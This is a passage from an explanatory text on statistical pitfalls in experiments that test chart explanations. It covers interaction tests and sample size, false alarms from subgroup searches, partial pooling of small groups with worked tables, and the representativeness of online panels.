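The habit of treating p = 0.05 as a boundary can also mislead researchers who compare groups. Suppose an explanation effect is 10 points among managers and 6 among engineers, each with a standard error of 4. The first effect is statistically significant (p = 0.01) and the second is not (p = 0.13), but this doesn't show that the explanation works only for managers. The two effects differ by only 4 points, and the standard error of that difference is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −7 to 15 points, so the data are compatible with engineers gaining more than managers.

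The right test is of the interaction, which is the difference between one group's effect and the other's. It needs many more people than a test of the overall effect. Suppose 400 people, half of them managers and half engineers, each rate one chart, and the standard deviation of the ratings is 20 points. If 200 of them see a misleading chart and 200 an accurate one, the standard error of the display effect is

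20 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 2 points

To find out whether the chart misleads managers more, the researchers have to split the sample into four groups of 100, and the standard error of the difference is

20 × √(4/100) = 4 points

Measuring the difference between managers and engineers as precisely as the overall effect would take 1,600 people, because halving a standard error requires four times as many. If the difference is also only half as large as the overall effect, the study would need 16 times the original sample to have the same chance of detecting it as of detecting the overall effect.

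Finding out who gains more from an explanation is harder still, because the explanation effect is itself a difference between two display effects.

| Quantity estimated with 400 people | Groups compared | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Display effect | 2 groups of 200 | 2 points |
| Difference in display effect between managers and engineers | 4 groups of 100 | 4 points |
| Explanation effect | 4 groups of 100 | 4 points |
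| Difference in explanation effect between managers and engineers | 8 groups of 50 | 8 points |

With a standard error of 8 points, an explanation would have to work about 16 points better for one group than another for the difference to be significant. Smaller differences would be much easier to detect if each person rated several misleading and accurate charts, because each person's ratings could then be compared with their own.

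Searching through many subgroups can also turn up differences by luck. Wijnker and colleagues report that the effect of the text cue differed between people who had stopped at high school and people with a graduate degree. Each group had about 90 people spread over four correction formats, so only about 23 in each group saw the text cue. Four levels of education and four formats allow nine separate interaction terms. If none of the differences were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be 37%. The researchers present the analysis as exploratory, and dashboard owners should treat it that way too.

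### Several small groups

An organisation may have hundreds of engineers and only a couple of dozen auditors. Analysing the auditors separately gives a very uncertain estimate, but lumping everyone together assumes that auditors respond exactly as engineers do. Partial pooling is a compromise that moves each group's estimate towards the overall average, and moves it further when the group's own data are weak:

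pooled estimate = w × group's own estimate + (1 − w) × overall average

w = τ² / (τ² + standard error²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across groups. In this invented example, τ is 4 points and the overall average, which gives more weight to groups with more precise estimates, is 8.2.

| Group | People | Explanation effect in the group's own data | Standard error | w | Pooled estimate |
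|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 400 | 8 | 4 | 0.50 | 8.1 |
| Managers | 100 | 14 | 8 | 0.20 | 9.3 |
| Auditors | 25 | −10 | 16 | 0.06 | 7.1 |

It is unclear whether the explanation works for auditors, because the 95% interval for their pooled estimate runs from about −4 to 18 points. Without pooling, the auditors' estimate suggests that the explanation made their judgement worse. However, an estimate that far from the average is unremarkable in a group of 25, and partial pooling gives it very little weight.

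The method assumes there was no prior reason to expect auditors to differ from other reviewers. If auditors already distrust every vendor's chart, an explanation may harm them by making them reject accurate charts too, and pooling would hide that harm. The analyst can account for this by including prior distrust in the model, which moves the estimates for auditors towards those for other sceptical reviewers. Three groups are also too few to estimate τ well, so its value has to come partly from earlier experiments or judgement. Reporting the results for both a small and a large τ shows how much they depend on its value.

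### Who joins an online panel

Most participants in these experiments were volunteers from online panels, which reach some people more easily than others. In the American correction study, 20% of participants had a graduate degree, compared with 9% of the population, and 21% had stopped at high school, compared with 40%. The vocational study aimed to correct this imbalance, but its sample was also skewed. Of the 206 people recruited for the survey, 76 did not finish it. Nearly four fifths of those who did were at the highest of the four vocational levels, and their graph literacy was high compared with that of representative samples.

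Random assignment gives a fair estimate of the average effect among the people who took part. The average may be different for the review committee if the effect varies between people and the committee has a different mix of them. Suppose an explanation has an effect of 12 points for people who are comfortable with charts and 4 points for people who aren't. The average effect would be 10.4 points on a panel where 80% are comfortable with charts, but 6.4 on a committee where only 30% are.

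Researchers who have measured that trait can reweight their results to match the committee's makeup, provided the panel includes enough people with and without it. Reweighting can't correct for something that nobody on the panel has, such as a working relationship with the vendor or responsibility for approving the model.
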